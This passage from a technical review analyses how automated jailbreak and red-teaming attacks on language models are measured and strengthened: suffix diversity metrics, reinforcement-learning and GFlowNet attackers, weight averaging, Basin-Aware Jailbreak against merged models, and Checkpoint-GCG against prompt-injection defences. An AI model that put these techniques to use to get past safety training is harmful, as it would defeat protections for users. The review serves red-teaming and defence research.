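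| Source of the suffixes | Suffixes tried per request | Mean edit distance | Working suffixes per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, every candidate from separate searches | 192,000 | 28 | about 12,000 |
| GCG, universal search | 257 | 51 | 30 |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 48 | 4 |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 70 | 11 |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 79 | 38 |

The two measures give the most different results for the 192,000 GCG candidates, which include by far the most working suffixes but have the lowest edit distance. The count is higher almost entirely because there were more attempts, since about 6% of them worked, compared with 5.5% of AmpleGCG's 200. A suffix also counts as new if only one token has changed.

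Edit distance does detect such near-copies, but the gap between 28 and 70 is hard to interpret. The average covers every suffix in the set, including those that fail. On a typical broken request, about 189 of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes failed, and the 11 that worked could be much more alike than the average suggests. Random strings would also have a high average edit distance, although hardly any would work.

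AmpleGCG's average distance between suffixes also rises from 48 to 79 as the number of suffixes grows. If the suffixes were drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the expected distance between two of them would not depend on how many were drawn. The rise probably comes from the decoding method, which penalises similarity and so makes suffixes differ more in a larger batch. The average therefore partly reflects the decoder and the batch size.

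### Embedding similarity

For readable attacks, researchers usually compare meanings. A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two suffixes' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity by the mean similarity over all pairs. Other papers report the mean distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Encoders learn mostly from ordinary sentences, so it is unclear what a distance between two gibberish suffixes means.

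The average distance between attacks can also hide clusters. Suppose 100 attacks consist of 50 copies of one text and 50 copies of another, with embeddings at right angles. About half of all pairs have distance 0 and half have distance 1, so the mean is about 0.5. A set of 100 texts that are all 0.5 apart has about the same mean, but a blocklist would need 100 strings to block that set and only two to block the first.

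Real attackers show a milder version of this. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two language models trained to write attacks, each with a success rate of about 87%. Their mean embedding distances were almost equal, at 0.36 and 0.38, but the second model's Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items from the same kind of similarities, was about 45% higher. Their scores for variety of wording also differed clearly, at 0.57 and 0.75.

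Embeddings also mix the topic of an attack with its tactic. Two prompts that ask for satirical articles about different crimes can have different embeddings, but a defence that recognises the satire trick could stop both. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two. They removed the part of each attack's embedding that lies in the subspace spanned by the attackers' goals, then compared what remained. This comes closer to measuring differences in tactics, which are what matter to a defender. Reading the attacks is still a useful check, because those from one method looked fairly uniform to Beutel and colleagues even though its diversity scores seemed high.

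### Union coverage

A set of attacks can also be judged by the requests it breaks. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one attack in the set breaks. If S(v) is the set of requests broken by variant v, and P is the set of all test requests, then

union coverage = |⋃ S(v)| / |P|

For a fixed set of N suffixes, each tried once on every request, this equals the ASR with N attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026), recommend reporting it together with a variant sensitivity measure:

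sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A sensitivity of 0 means all variants succeed equally often, and a value near 1 means the best variant succeeds far more often than the average one.

Maple and colleagues tested nine variants of PAIR and 36 of bijection learning on 100 requests. Neither attack uses adversarial suffixes. In PAIR, a language model rewrites a prompt based on the target model's answers. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a code through examples and then sends the request in that code.

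| Attack | Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 40% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 52% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

An attacker can clearly do more with several variants than with the best one alone. Maple and colleagues also conclude that the variants complement each other by breaking different requests. The variants did break different requests, but that does not establish that they work in different ways, because repeated tries of one attack can also break different requests by chance.

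Together, the three PAIR prompt templates broke nearly as many requests as they would if their successes were independent. With three rounds of rewriting, they individually broke 53%, 55% and 69% of requests on Mistral-7B. Independent successes would give a union of 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or about 93%, and the measured union was 88%. With one and two rounds, the expected unions were 49% and 79%, and the measured unions were 48% and 75%. Showing that variety matters would require comparing three templates with three runs of the same template.

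The 81% for bijection learning came from a variant whose code left every letter unchanged, so the request was not encoded. Six of the 36 variants were like this, and together they broke 95% of the requests. Their mean ASR was 66%, so the sensitivity among these six is only 0.19, compared with 0.80 for all 36. The sensitivity measure depends heavily on which weak variants a tester includes.

Neither number measures how many defences are needed. A thousand suffixes could have a union coverage of 100%, and one perplexity filter could still block them all.

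### What SALSA's budget curve shows

Rajput and Subramanyam do not quantify how much SALSA's suffixes differ. Their main evidence that the suffixes do differ is that SALSA's attack success rate on Llama-2-13B-chat grows with the number of suffixes per request. They argue that a generator that kept producing the same few very reliable suffixes would do almost as well with a small number per request, whereas SALSA's success rate falls steeply when fewer are used. They conclude that SALSA's success is spread over many individually weak suffixes.

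The table below compares the measured ASR with the predictions of two simple models. In the first, every suffix has an independent 5% chance of working on every request. In the second, the chance is 6% on three quarters of the requests and 2% on the rest, so the average is still 5%.

| Suffixes per request | Measured ASR | 5% on every request | 6% on most requests, 2% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
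| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% | 52% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% | 69% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% | 87% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 97% |

The measured curve is below the first model's at 50 and 100 suffixes. Unequal difficulty can explain this, because most requests still unbroken after 50 attempts are hard. The two groups are invented, but even this small difference in difficulty brings the model close to the measurements.

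Near-copies would cause a similar shortfall. About 36 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would give an ASR of 84%, so the 50 suffixes could be equivalent to 36 different ones. We can't tell from the curve alone whether near-copies or unequal difficulty caused the shortfall.

The shortfall may also not be real. The 5% comes from five successes on 100 requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. With 15 suffixes, a constant rate of 2% would give 26%, and 11% would give 83%. A constant rate of 4% gives 46%, 64%, 87% and 98% for the last four rows, which is also a fair fit. When Rajput and Subramanyam repeated the test with 100 suffixes and five random seeds, the average ASR was 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which almost eliminates the gap from 99%.

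The curve rules out one kind of collapse. If all the suffixes were identical and the target always chose its most likely next word, the ASR would stay at 5%. But if the target chooses words with some randomness, repeating a single suffix also produces a rising curve. The missing control is to try one SALSA suffix 100 times on each request.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

AmpleGCG and SALSA learn by imitating stored suffixes, and their training penalises them for making any stored suffix very unlikely. Other attackers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual objective is the average reward,

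Σ p(x) · R(x)

where p(x) is the probability of producing attack x and R(x) is its reward. Suppose one attack earns 0.9 and another 0.8. Moving probability from the second to the first always raises the average, so the best policy never uses the second. If both earn the same, every mixture of them scores equally well. Nothing in the objective favours keeping both, and an attacker that happens to find one first may simply go on repeating it.

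Developers often subtract a penalty, λ times the KL divergence between the attacker and the model it started from. The best policy then makes each attack's probability proportional to

p_start(x) · exp(R(x)/λ)

which keeps some variety in principle. With λ = 0.01, however, the attack worth 0.9 becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the one worth 0.8, if both were equally likely at the start.

Beutel and colleagues trained an attacker only for success. It reached an attack success rate of 96% on GPT-4 Turbo, but the mean embedding distance between its attacks was 0.02, compared with 0.24 for unsuccessful attacks from the untrained model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, to train an attacker against the small model Gemma-2b-it. It succeeded 98% of the time by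 repeatedly producing almost the same prompt. That prompt also worked 91% of the time on Mistral-7B, but never on nine other models.

Tava, in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), replicated an earlier report of this narrowing. He alternately trained an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B and a defender based on Phi-4-mini, rewarding the attacker only for success. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests. To measure diversity retention, Tava summed the mean embedding distances within each request and divided by the same sum for the untrained attacker, so a value of 1 means no loss.

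After 24 attacker updates, retention in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the first-attempt ASR against the original defender rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. Near-duplicates grew from at most 4.5% of pairs to between 13% and 21%. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% early in training to 63% by the end.

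In two runs, diversity rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, before falling. Part of the later fall may reflect longer attacks, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. He also looked at the results before deciding when to stop training, which can exaggerate the loss of diversity. Still, all three runs ended with less diversity and much more success.

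These attackers write readable prompts, but the argument about the objective also applies to suffixes. The suffix generator in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* also learns by trial and error, so a high success rate would not show that its suffixes form a broad family.

### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to reward the attacker for being different as well as successful. Zhao and colleagues explain why a common version of this reward becomes less effective as attacks accumulate. It compares each new attack with the average of all earlier ones, and after 10,000 attacks, one more can change that average by only about one part in 10,000. An attacker that finds an unusual prompt can therefore repeat it many times and still receive almost the full novelty reward.

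DiveR-CT compares a new attack only with its 16 nearest neighbours among the earlier ones. Each exact copy immediately becomes one of the next copy's neighbours, so after 16 copies the reward for another is at its minimum. The method also stops rewarding extra harmfulness once the attacks pass a set threshold, which leaves the attacker freer to explore. These changes raised wording variety from 0.57 to 0.75 at an attack success rate of 87%.

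Training an attacker to raise one diversity score can lower another. In one of their comparisons, the attacker was rewarded for distance from all earlier attacks instead of the nearest 16. The mean embedding distance, which it was trained to increase, rose from 0.39 to 0.41, but wording variety fell from 0.83 to 0.79.

Beutel and colleagues instead used an attacker that makes a series of attempts at the same goal. Its reward depends on how far each attempt is from the most similar earlier one, measured after removing the topic. Style diversity rose from 0.05 with plain reinforcement learning to 0.48, while the ASR fell from 96% to 79%. With an older novelty reward, diversity reached only 0.21 and the ASR, which varied greatly between runs, was 69%. They also had to penalise long attacks, because an attacker can raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, which would be even easier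 with gibberish suffixes.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, replace the objective instead of adding a bonus to it. The attacker should produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so attacks worth 0.9 and 0.8 would appear in the ratio 9 to 8. Lee and colleagues train for this by minimising

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible attacks. If the loss is zero for every x, then p(x) = R(x)/Z, as intended. The reward combines how harmful the target's answer is with how natural the prompt looks, and adjustable exponents set the weight of each. Steep exponents bring back much of the narrowing, so the method still needs careful tuning.

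The GFlowNet attacker alone succeeded only 12% of the time against Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues then collected the successful, natural-looking prompts it had found during training and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them all equally. This raised the success rate to 85%. On the ten other models, success ranged from 23% to 77%, whereas the REINFORCE attacker had failed completely on nine of them. In a run against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first step took almost two days and the second took two hours. Lee and colleagues left applying the method to suffixes for future work.

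The value of Z is hard to learn because it is a sum over an enormous number of possible texts, and a poor estimate makes training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues, in *Stable-GFlowNet* (May 2026), remove it by comparing two attacks x and y:

(log [p(x)/p(y)] − log [R(x)/R(y)])²

The same Z would apply to both attacks, so it cancels. They also ignored pairs whose rewards were too close to distinguish from noise. To measure variety, they sampled 1,024 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from each attacker and clustered the successful ones by embedding similarity.

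| Attacker | Success rate | Clusters of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Three of these attackers have almost identical success rates, but their numbers of clusters differ by a factor of more than 40. Counting clusters avoids the problem with averages, although the exact count depends on how similar two attacks must be to share a cluster.

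Much of the improvement comes from a change to the reward rather than removing Z. With the older loss, replacing the penalty for unlikely text with a simple fluency cut-off raised the number of clusters from 14 to 67. The new loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring noisy pairs raised it to 121. Without a fluency requirement, neither version found a successful attack, because the harmfulness classifier gave gibberish a middling score and the attackers got stuck producing it. The cut-off excludes the kind of text that GCG produces, so these cluster counts can't be applied to families of gibberish suffixes.

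### Success after earlier attacks are blocked

The most direct way to check whether two sets of attacks differ in a way that matters to a defender is to block one and try the other. Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse the attacks from one method, then measured how often the other method succeeded. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time against a target trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet succeeded only 0.03% of the time against a target trained on Stable-GFlowNet attacks.

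Blocking the broader set also blocked almost all of the narrower one, but not the other way round. No distance measure could reveal this asymmetry, because the distance between two sets is the same in both directions. The test also detects overlap that a count of clusters would miss. Training on only 18 clusters of GFlowNet attacks cut Stable-GFlowNet's success from 93% to 22.5%, even though Stable-GFlowNet's attacks formed 134 clusters.

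The result still applies to only one defence. A filter built from the same GFlowNet attacks might let through far more of the Stable-GFlowNet attacks, or far fewer. The test also needs a limit on false refusals. For a suffix family, a defender can test on fresh suffixes from a second generator as well as the first. If success falls to nearly zero on those from the first generator but not on those from the second, the defence depends on a feature that the first family shares and the second lacks.

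## Averaging model weights: what it could add and what has been tested

In two of Tava's three runs, the attacker wrote more varied attacks partway through training than at the start, and then the variety fell. Someone who saved checkpoints during training would have some versions of the attacker that write more varied attacks and others that succeed more often, and might want to combine them. Weight averaging is a way to do this with little compute. It sets each parameter of a new model to the mean of that parameter's values in the checkpoints, so the new model is no larger than a single checkpoint and takes no more compute to run.

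Nobody seems to have published a test of weight averaging on a suffix generator. The closest evidence comes from attacks on image classifiers, a search for suffixes that work on many merged models, and an attack that uses a model's checkpoints one after another.

### Why averaged weights can work

*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging for image classifiers. Training usually ends with smaller and smaller updates, so the weights settle. Stochastic weight averaging keeps the updates large, or makes them large again at intervals, so the weights keep moving among many good solutions. It saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and averages them. In one experiment, the individual copies classified about 65% of images correctly, and a network using their averaged weights classified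 81.7% correctly. For networks that had already finished ordinary training, the gain was smaller, between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points on ImageNet.

The copies lie around the edge of a region of weights where the loss is low, and their average lies nearer the centre. The average often has a slightly higher loss on the training data but makes fewer errors on new data. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to a small shift between the low-loss regions for training data and new data. A point near the edge of the training region can fall outside the region for new data, while a central point probably stays inside both.

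A network with only two weights shows why the copies must lie in one connected region. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its task is to return the input unchanged. Any pair with ab = 1 does this perfectly. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) average to (1.5, 0.75), which multiplies the input by 1.125, a small error. But the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), which always returns zero.

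Checkpoints from one training run usually behave like (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), as do many models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model. Researchers call an average of such models a model soup, and the wider practice of combining weights model merging. Averaging networks from separate random starts is riskier. A curve of low loss often connects them, but their average lies on the straight line between them, where the loss may be high.

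### Averaging generators, source models or suffixes

An attacker could apply averaging at three points. Averaging a generator's checkpoints gives a new generator, which will output suffixes with different probabilities. Averaging several source models gives a new source model, and the attacker then runs an ordinary search against it in the hope that the suffix will transfer better. (Attacking the source models together without merging them is an ensemble attack.)

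Averaging the suffixes themselves does not work directly. A model stores each token as a number in a vocabulary list, and the token halfway between numbers 400 and 600 has nothing to do with either. An attacker can instead average the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent tokens, but the result generally lies between real tokens and corresponds to no text that a user could type. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) describes the resulting "projection gap", in which a prompt that works as a set of embeddings can lose its effect when the attacker replaces each embedding with a real token. The paper's search method starts with blends of tokens and gradually forces each blend towards a single token, which reduces this loss of effect at the end.

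### Why an averaged generator is not a mixture

Suppose a generator can write three types of suffix, and two of its checkpoints each write a different type most often. An attacker can combine the checkpoints by choosing one at random for each suffix, which gives a mixture, or by averaging their logits, the scores that a model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities.

| Generator | Type A | Type B | Type C |
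|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 1% | 80% | 19% |
| Mixture of both | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19% |
| Averaged logits | 24% | 24% | 52% |

The mixture takes the ordinary mean of the two probabilities. Averaging logits instead makes each probability proportional to √(p₁ · p₂), which is √(0.80 × 0.01), or about 0.089, for types A and B, and 0.19 for type C. Dividing these values by their total, 0.369, gives the last row. Type C becomes the most common, though it is not the most likely type under either checkpoint, because types A and B each have a probability of only 0.01 under one of the checkpoints.

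Whether this helps the attacker depends on which types work. If A and B work and C fails, 81% of the suffixes from either checkpoint or the mixture succeed, but only 48% of those from the generator with averaged logits do. If only C works, averaging the logits raises the success rate from 19% to 52%.

A filter that blocks A and B but misses C would let through 19% of the suffixes from either checkpoint, but 52% of those from the generator with averaged logits. So a filter that does well against each checkpoint separately may still do badly against their average. This can't happen with the mixture, where the share that gets through is always the mean of the shares for the separate checkpoints.

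Real generators write a suffix token by token, which creates another difference. Suppose that at each position checkpoint 1 writes token X with 99% probability and token Y otherwise, while checkpoint 2 does the reverse. The mixture produces suffixes that are almost all X or almost all Y. With averaged logits, X and Y are equally likely at every position, so nearly every 20-token suffix is a blend that neither checkpoint would write. A real generator takes earlier tokens into account and would probably blend less. Its blends might be new attacks or useless strings, and we could only find out by experiment.

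### When averaging weights resembles averaging logits

Averaging weights and averaging logits are different operations. They give exactly the same result if the checkpoints differ only in the last linear layer, since the logits are then a linear function of the weights that differ. Otherwise, the similarity depends on how close the checkpoints are. Izmailov and colleagues show this by expanding an output f around the average weights w̄:

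f(wᵢ) = f(w̄) + ∇f(w̄) · (wᵢ − w̄) + terms of order |wᵢ − w̄|²

The deviations wᵢ − w̄ add up to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over the checkpoints. The mean output then differs from the output at the mean weights only by the squared terms. Halving the checkpoints' distances from their average roughly halves the differences between their outputs, but reduces the squared terms to about a quarter of their size.

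The argument works for any smooth output, so averaging the weights approximates both averaging the logits and averaging the probabilities, as a mixture does. Both can be true because the two kinds of averaging give nearly the same predictions when the checkpoints' predictions are close. For example, if two checkpoints give probabilities (0.42, 0.38, 0.20) and (0.38, 0.42, 0.20), averaging either their logits or their probabilities gives (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) to two decimals.

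In an experiment with image classifiers, successive checkpoints gave the same label to at most 87.3% of test images. A network with the checkpoints' averaged weights and an ensemble that averaged their predictions agreed on 95.3%. Weight averaging therefore approximated the ensemble well but not exactly, even for checkpoints from a training method designed to keep them close together.

Checkpoints as different as those in the table may be too far apart for the approximation to hold. Averaging their weights might then match neither the third row nor the fourth. If the loss is high between them, the averaged generator could produce mostly suffixes that fail. Weight averaging is therefore a safe substitute for a mixture mainly when the checkpoints already produce similar suffixes, and an attacker gains least from combining them in that case.

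Averaging weights also saves less for a suffix generator than for a classifier. An ensemble of ten classifiers must run all ten on every image, so replacing them with one averaged network cuts the computation to a tenth. An attacker who uses a mixture of ten generator checkpoints runs only one of them for each suffix, so averaging would save only the storage for the other nine.

Liao and Sun used a single checkpoint in each AmpleGCG experiment, sometimes an intermediate one and sometimes the last. A fair test of averaging would compare the best single checkpoint, the averaged checkpoints and the mixture, with the same number of suffixes for each. It would also need to test all three against a defence built from the single checkpoint's output, because a method could achieve a higher success rate with a narrower set of suffixes.

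### Image attacks that use nearby weights

Researchers have tested averaged source models on images. An adversarial image contains pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel it but are too small for a person to notice.

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, took a trained ResNet-50 classifier and continued training it with large updates for a few more passes through the data, saving the weights four times per pass. They tested two attacks on 2,000 images and eight target models, including a separately trained ResNet-50. One attack used a single network with the average of the saved weights. The other kept the saved networks separate and used a different one to compute the gradient at each step, which takes hardly any extra computation.

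| Source | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | Mean of all eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 45% | 30% | 17% | 5% | 23% |
| Averaged weights | 85% | 64% | 42% | 12% | 50% |
| Random variations around the average | 90% | 72% | 47% | 14% | 56% |
| Saved weights kept separate | 95% | 86% | 68% | 25% | 71% |

Averaging more than doubled the mean success rate, but keeping the saved networks separate added another 21 percentage points. Random variations around the average recovered only about a quarter of that gain, so it must depend partly on the particular directions in which training moved the weights.

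Gubri and colleagues attribute the gain from averaging to a flatter loss surface. When they moved the weights a fixed distance in random directions, the loss rose by about 0.40 for the averaged network and 6.67 for the original one. An attack found on a flat surface should still work if the target's surface is slightly shifted. Flatness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the saved networks were also flatter than the original, but attacks made on them individually transferred less well.

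An older method uses weights from several regions. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) treated the target's unknown weights as random and tried to sample from their probability distribution given the training data. Their training procedure adds noise and periodically restarts with large updates, so it can reach several separate solutions. The attack aims to lower the average probability of the correct label over all the samples. Averaging the weights themselves would be risky, since samples from different solutions could cancel out, as the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) do. On ImageNet the method reached success rates of up to 94%, using about a fifth of the computation needed to train an ensemble of independent networks.

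Later results for LGV are less impressive. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared it with other attacks on 13 models and defences. The average success rate was 58.8% for LGV, 66.8% for a plain ensemble of four different networks, and 74.1% for a newer Bayesian method called MBA. The ensemble's average is partly inflated because it includes results on the ensemble's own four networks. The ranking was the same on the four vision transformers tested, which were not source models, with averages of 45%, 54% and 71%.

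These results suggest that averaging the weights of source models could improve the transfer of suffixes, and that using the same models separately might improve it more. But the evidence is indirect, because a suffix search can't move in tiny steps and so may benefit less from a flatter loss.

### One suffix for a range of merged models

The target model's weights can also be averaged. People often merge fine-tuned versions of an open model, for example to combine skills in programming and mathematics, and an attacker may not know which versions went into a merged model. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, August 2026) presents an attack designed for this case called Basin-Aware Jailbreak, where the "basin" is the connected low-loss region.

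They describe each merged model as

θ(α) = θ_pre + Σ αₖ · (θₖ − θ_pre)

where θ_pre is the shared starting model, θₖ is a fine-tuned version, and αₖ sets how much of that version's change to include. If the αₖ add up to 1, the result is a weighted average of the fine-tuned versions. For a request x, the attack looks for a suffix s that solves

min over s, max over α, of L(x + s, θ(α))

The loss L measures how far a suffix is from success, based on the model's internal state instead of the probability of an affirmative opening. The search alternates between improving the suffix against the current merged model and changing α to find a merged model on which the suffix works less well. It produces a separate suffix for each request. Zhe and colleagues call the result universal because it works across models, which isn't the usual meaning of a universal suffix.

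They fine-tuned each of six chat models on five tasks. Each test used three of a model's five fine-tuned versions for the search and a merge of the other two as the target. The attack succeeded between 61% and 89% of the time, depending on the starting model. The table gives more detail for three of the six models.

| Attack or condition | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three older attacks with the same access and computation | 42% | 30% | 62% |
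| Basin-Aware Jailbreak with random α | 32% | 40% | 69% |
| Basin-Aware Jailbreak | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| The same, on fine-tuned models without merging (mean of five) | 38% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, under the strongest of six standard defences | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| The same, after refusal training on its own suffixes | 18% | 16% | 21% |

Averaging the source models doesn't explain the result by itself; searching for the most resistant merged model also matters. With random merges, the success rate was 9 to 33 points lower across the six starting models, and on Llama-2-7B the attack did worse than the best earlier attack.

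Zhe and colleagues conclude that merging exposes a weakness that the versions share through their starting model, even though the merged models refused nearly all harmful requests without an attack. The attack's lower success on unmerged models fits this conclusion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that suffixes optimised on merged models work best on similar models. Optimising suffixes on unmerged models and testing them on both kinds could separate the two explanations. Success also depended on which tasks were combined in the target. On Llama-2-7B, it ranged from 44% to 76%, averaged over four merging methods. Zhe and colleagues suggest that the hardest combination may lie in a different basin, but they did not measure this.

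The judge seems fairly reliable. Two people read 50 of the answers it had counted as successes on Llama-2-7B and rated 34 as specific and harmful. The other 16 addressed the request but were vague or incomplete. Counting only the specific answers would reduce the 66% to about 45%.

Among the standard defences, a perplexity filter had no effect, and reminders in the prompt lowered success by 4 to 9 points. The strongest of these defences trained one of the fine-tuned versions to consider the intent behind a request before merging. For this defence, another table in the paper gives 47% on Llama-3-8B and 42% on Qwen-7B, without explaining the difference. Training the merged model to refuse 1,000 prompts with suffixes from the attack worked much better. For that result, the paper reports neither a fresh search against the retrained model nor a rate of false refusals.

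### Checkpoints as stepping stones

An attacker can also use checkpoints without averaging them. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection that fine-tune a model to ignore planted instructions. Training produces a series of checkpoints, from the undefended model to the fully defended one.

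Checkpoint-GCG first attacks an early checkpoint, when the defence is still weak. It then uses the resulting suffix to start the search against the next checkpoint, and repeats this until it reaches the final model. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a suffix that works on one should need only small changes to work on the next. Ordinary GCG starts from an arbitrary string and has to find a working suffix for the final model in a single search.

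Against SecAlign, ordinary GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 samples with Llama-3-8B, while Checkpoint-GCG reached up to 96% across three models. Extra computation doesn't explain the gap, because with the same number of search steps on 20 samples with more varied planted instructions, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% and ordinary GCG on 15%. However, the main test only asked the model to print a fixed word, which is easier to obtain than a detailed harmful answer.

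Outsiders rarely have a defender's checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues also built substitutes from the weights of the undefended and defended models:

w(t) = (1 − t) · w_undefended + t · w_defended

Each substitute is a weighted average of the two models, with the weight t rising in small steps from 0 to 1. This version succeeded on 18 of 20 samples (90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 97%). Averaging is useful here because it provides a gradual path from the weak model to the strong one, which merging all the checkpoints into a single model would remove.

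The method can also produce suffixes that work beyond one prompt and one model. A suffix from the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B worked on 75% of 198 new samples for that model, compared with 0% for a suffix from ordinary GCG. Without further search, it also worked on 64% of samples for a newer defended model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Suffixes found on defended Mistral and Qwen models did not transfer to that target at all. A low success rate for GCG on the final model may only mean that the search started in a bad place. A defence's developer already has the checkpoints and can run the stronger test before release.

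### Merging as a defence

Merging can also improve a model's defences. In *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Gallego (2024) averaged the weights of a chat model equally with those of a critic from the same model family, which other researchers had fine-tuned to judge answers. He combined this with self-critique, in which the model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. He tested the defence on jailbreak prompts collected from internet forums, not on adversarial suffixes.

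| Defence | ASR on Mistral-7B | ASR on Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| Merging only | 88% | 79% |
| Self-critique only | 79% | 10% |
| Self-critique with a separate critic model | 54% | 4% |
| Merging and self-critique | 21% | 0% |

Merging alone barely helped Mistral-7B and made Mixtral-8x7B more vulnerable, although Gallego describes the merged models as more robust even without rewriting. Merging helped when the merged model also criticised and rewrote its own draft. On Mistral-7B, this worked much better than using the same critic as a separate model, perhaps because the merged model is better at rewriting the answer. Merging did not lower the average score on six general benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure false refusals. Drafting, criticising and rewriting also takes three rounds of generation.

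To avoid that drawback, Gallego trained the 7-billion-parameter models to give the rewritten answers directly. The ASR fell to 2% with or without merging. On jailbreak templates left out of training, it was 2% for the merged model and 6% for the unmerged one, so most of the protection came from the training.

Zhe and colleagues tested a different use of merging, in which the developer sets each fine-tuned version's weight αₖ according to its estimated safety. This reduced their suffixes' success rate by only 2 to 4 points. All the versions started from the same model and already refused plain harmful requests, so giving more weight to the safest ones could not remove a weakness they all shared.

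## Combining source models and combining attacks

Merging turns several models into one, while an ensemble keeps them separate and combines information from them, such as their gradients or the suffixes found on them. Researchers also use "ensemble" for a set of finished attacks that they try one after another. Success with one of these three procedures is only weak evidence that the others will work.

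### Summing losses, pooling suffixes and taking turns

In a summed-loss ensemble, the attacker searches for one suffix s that works on several source models at once:

minimise over s: Σₘ Σₓ Lₘ(x + s)

Lₘ(x + s) is GCG's loss on source model m for request x followed by suffix s. Zou and colleagues summed this loss over the source models for their transfer attacks. Each step needs gradients from every model, and adding them is straightforward only if all the models split text into the same tokens.

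With pooled training, the attacker searches on each source model, puts the resulting suffixes in one list and trains a generator on the list. If Dₘ is the set of suffixes from model m, the generator p should

maximise: Σₘ Σ log p(s), where the inner sum runs over the suffixes s in Dₘ

A source model that supplies more suffixes has more influence. The models do not need to share a set of tokens, because only the text of the suffixes is added to the list.

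An attacker can also try finished attacks in turn and count any success. If bᵥ(x) is 1 when attack v breaks request x and 0 otherwise, the result for that request is

b(x) = maxᵥ bᵥ(x)

and the mean of b(x) over all requests is the union coverage. This takes up to one attempt on the target per attack, whereas a summed-loss search can end in a single suffix that needs only one.

### The average and the worst case

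A low sum of losses can hide a failure on one model. Suppose two suffixes have these losses on three source models:

| Suffix | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.07 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Minimising the average loss selects suffix A, while minimising the highest loss selects suffix B. If a suffix breaks a model whenever its loss on that model is below 1.5, A breaks two models and B breaks all three. If the threshold is 1.0, A still breaks two but B breaks none. Minimising the highest loss suits an attacker who must break every model, but it can sacrifice easy successes to lower the loss on a model that is hard to break.

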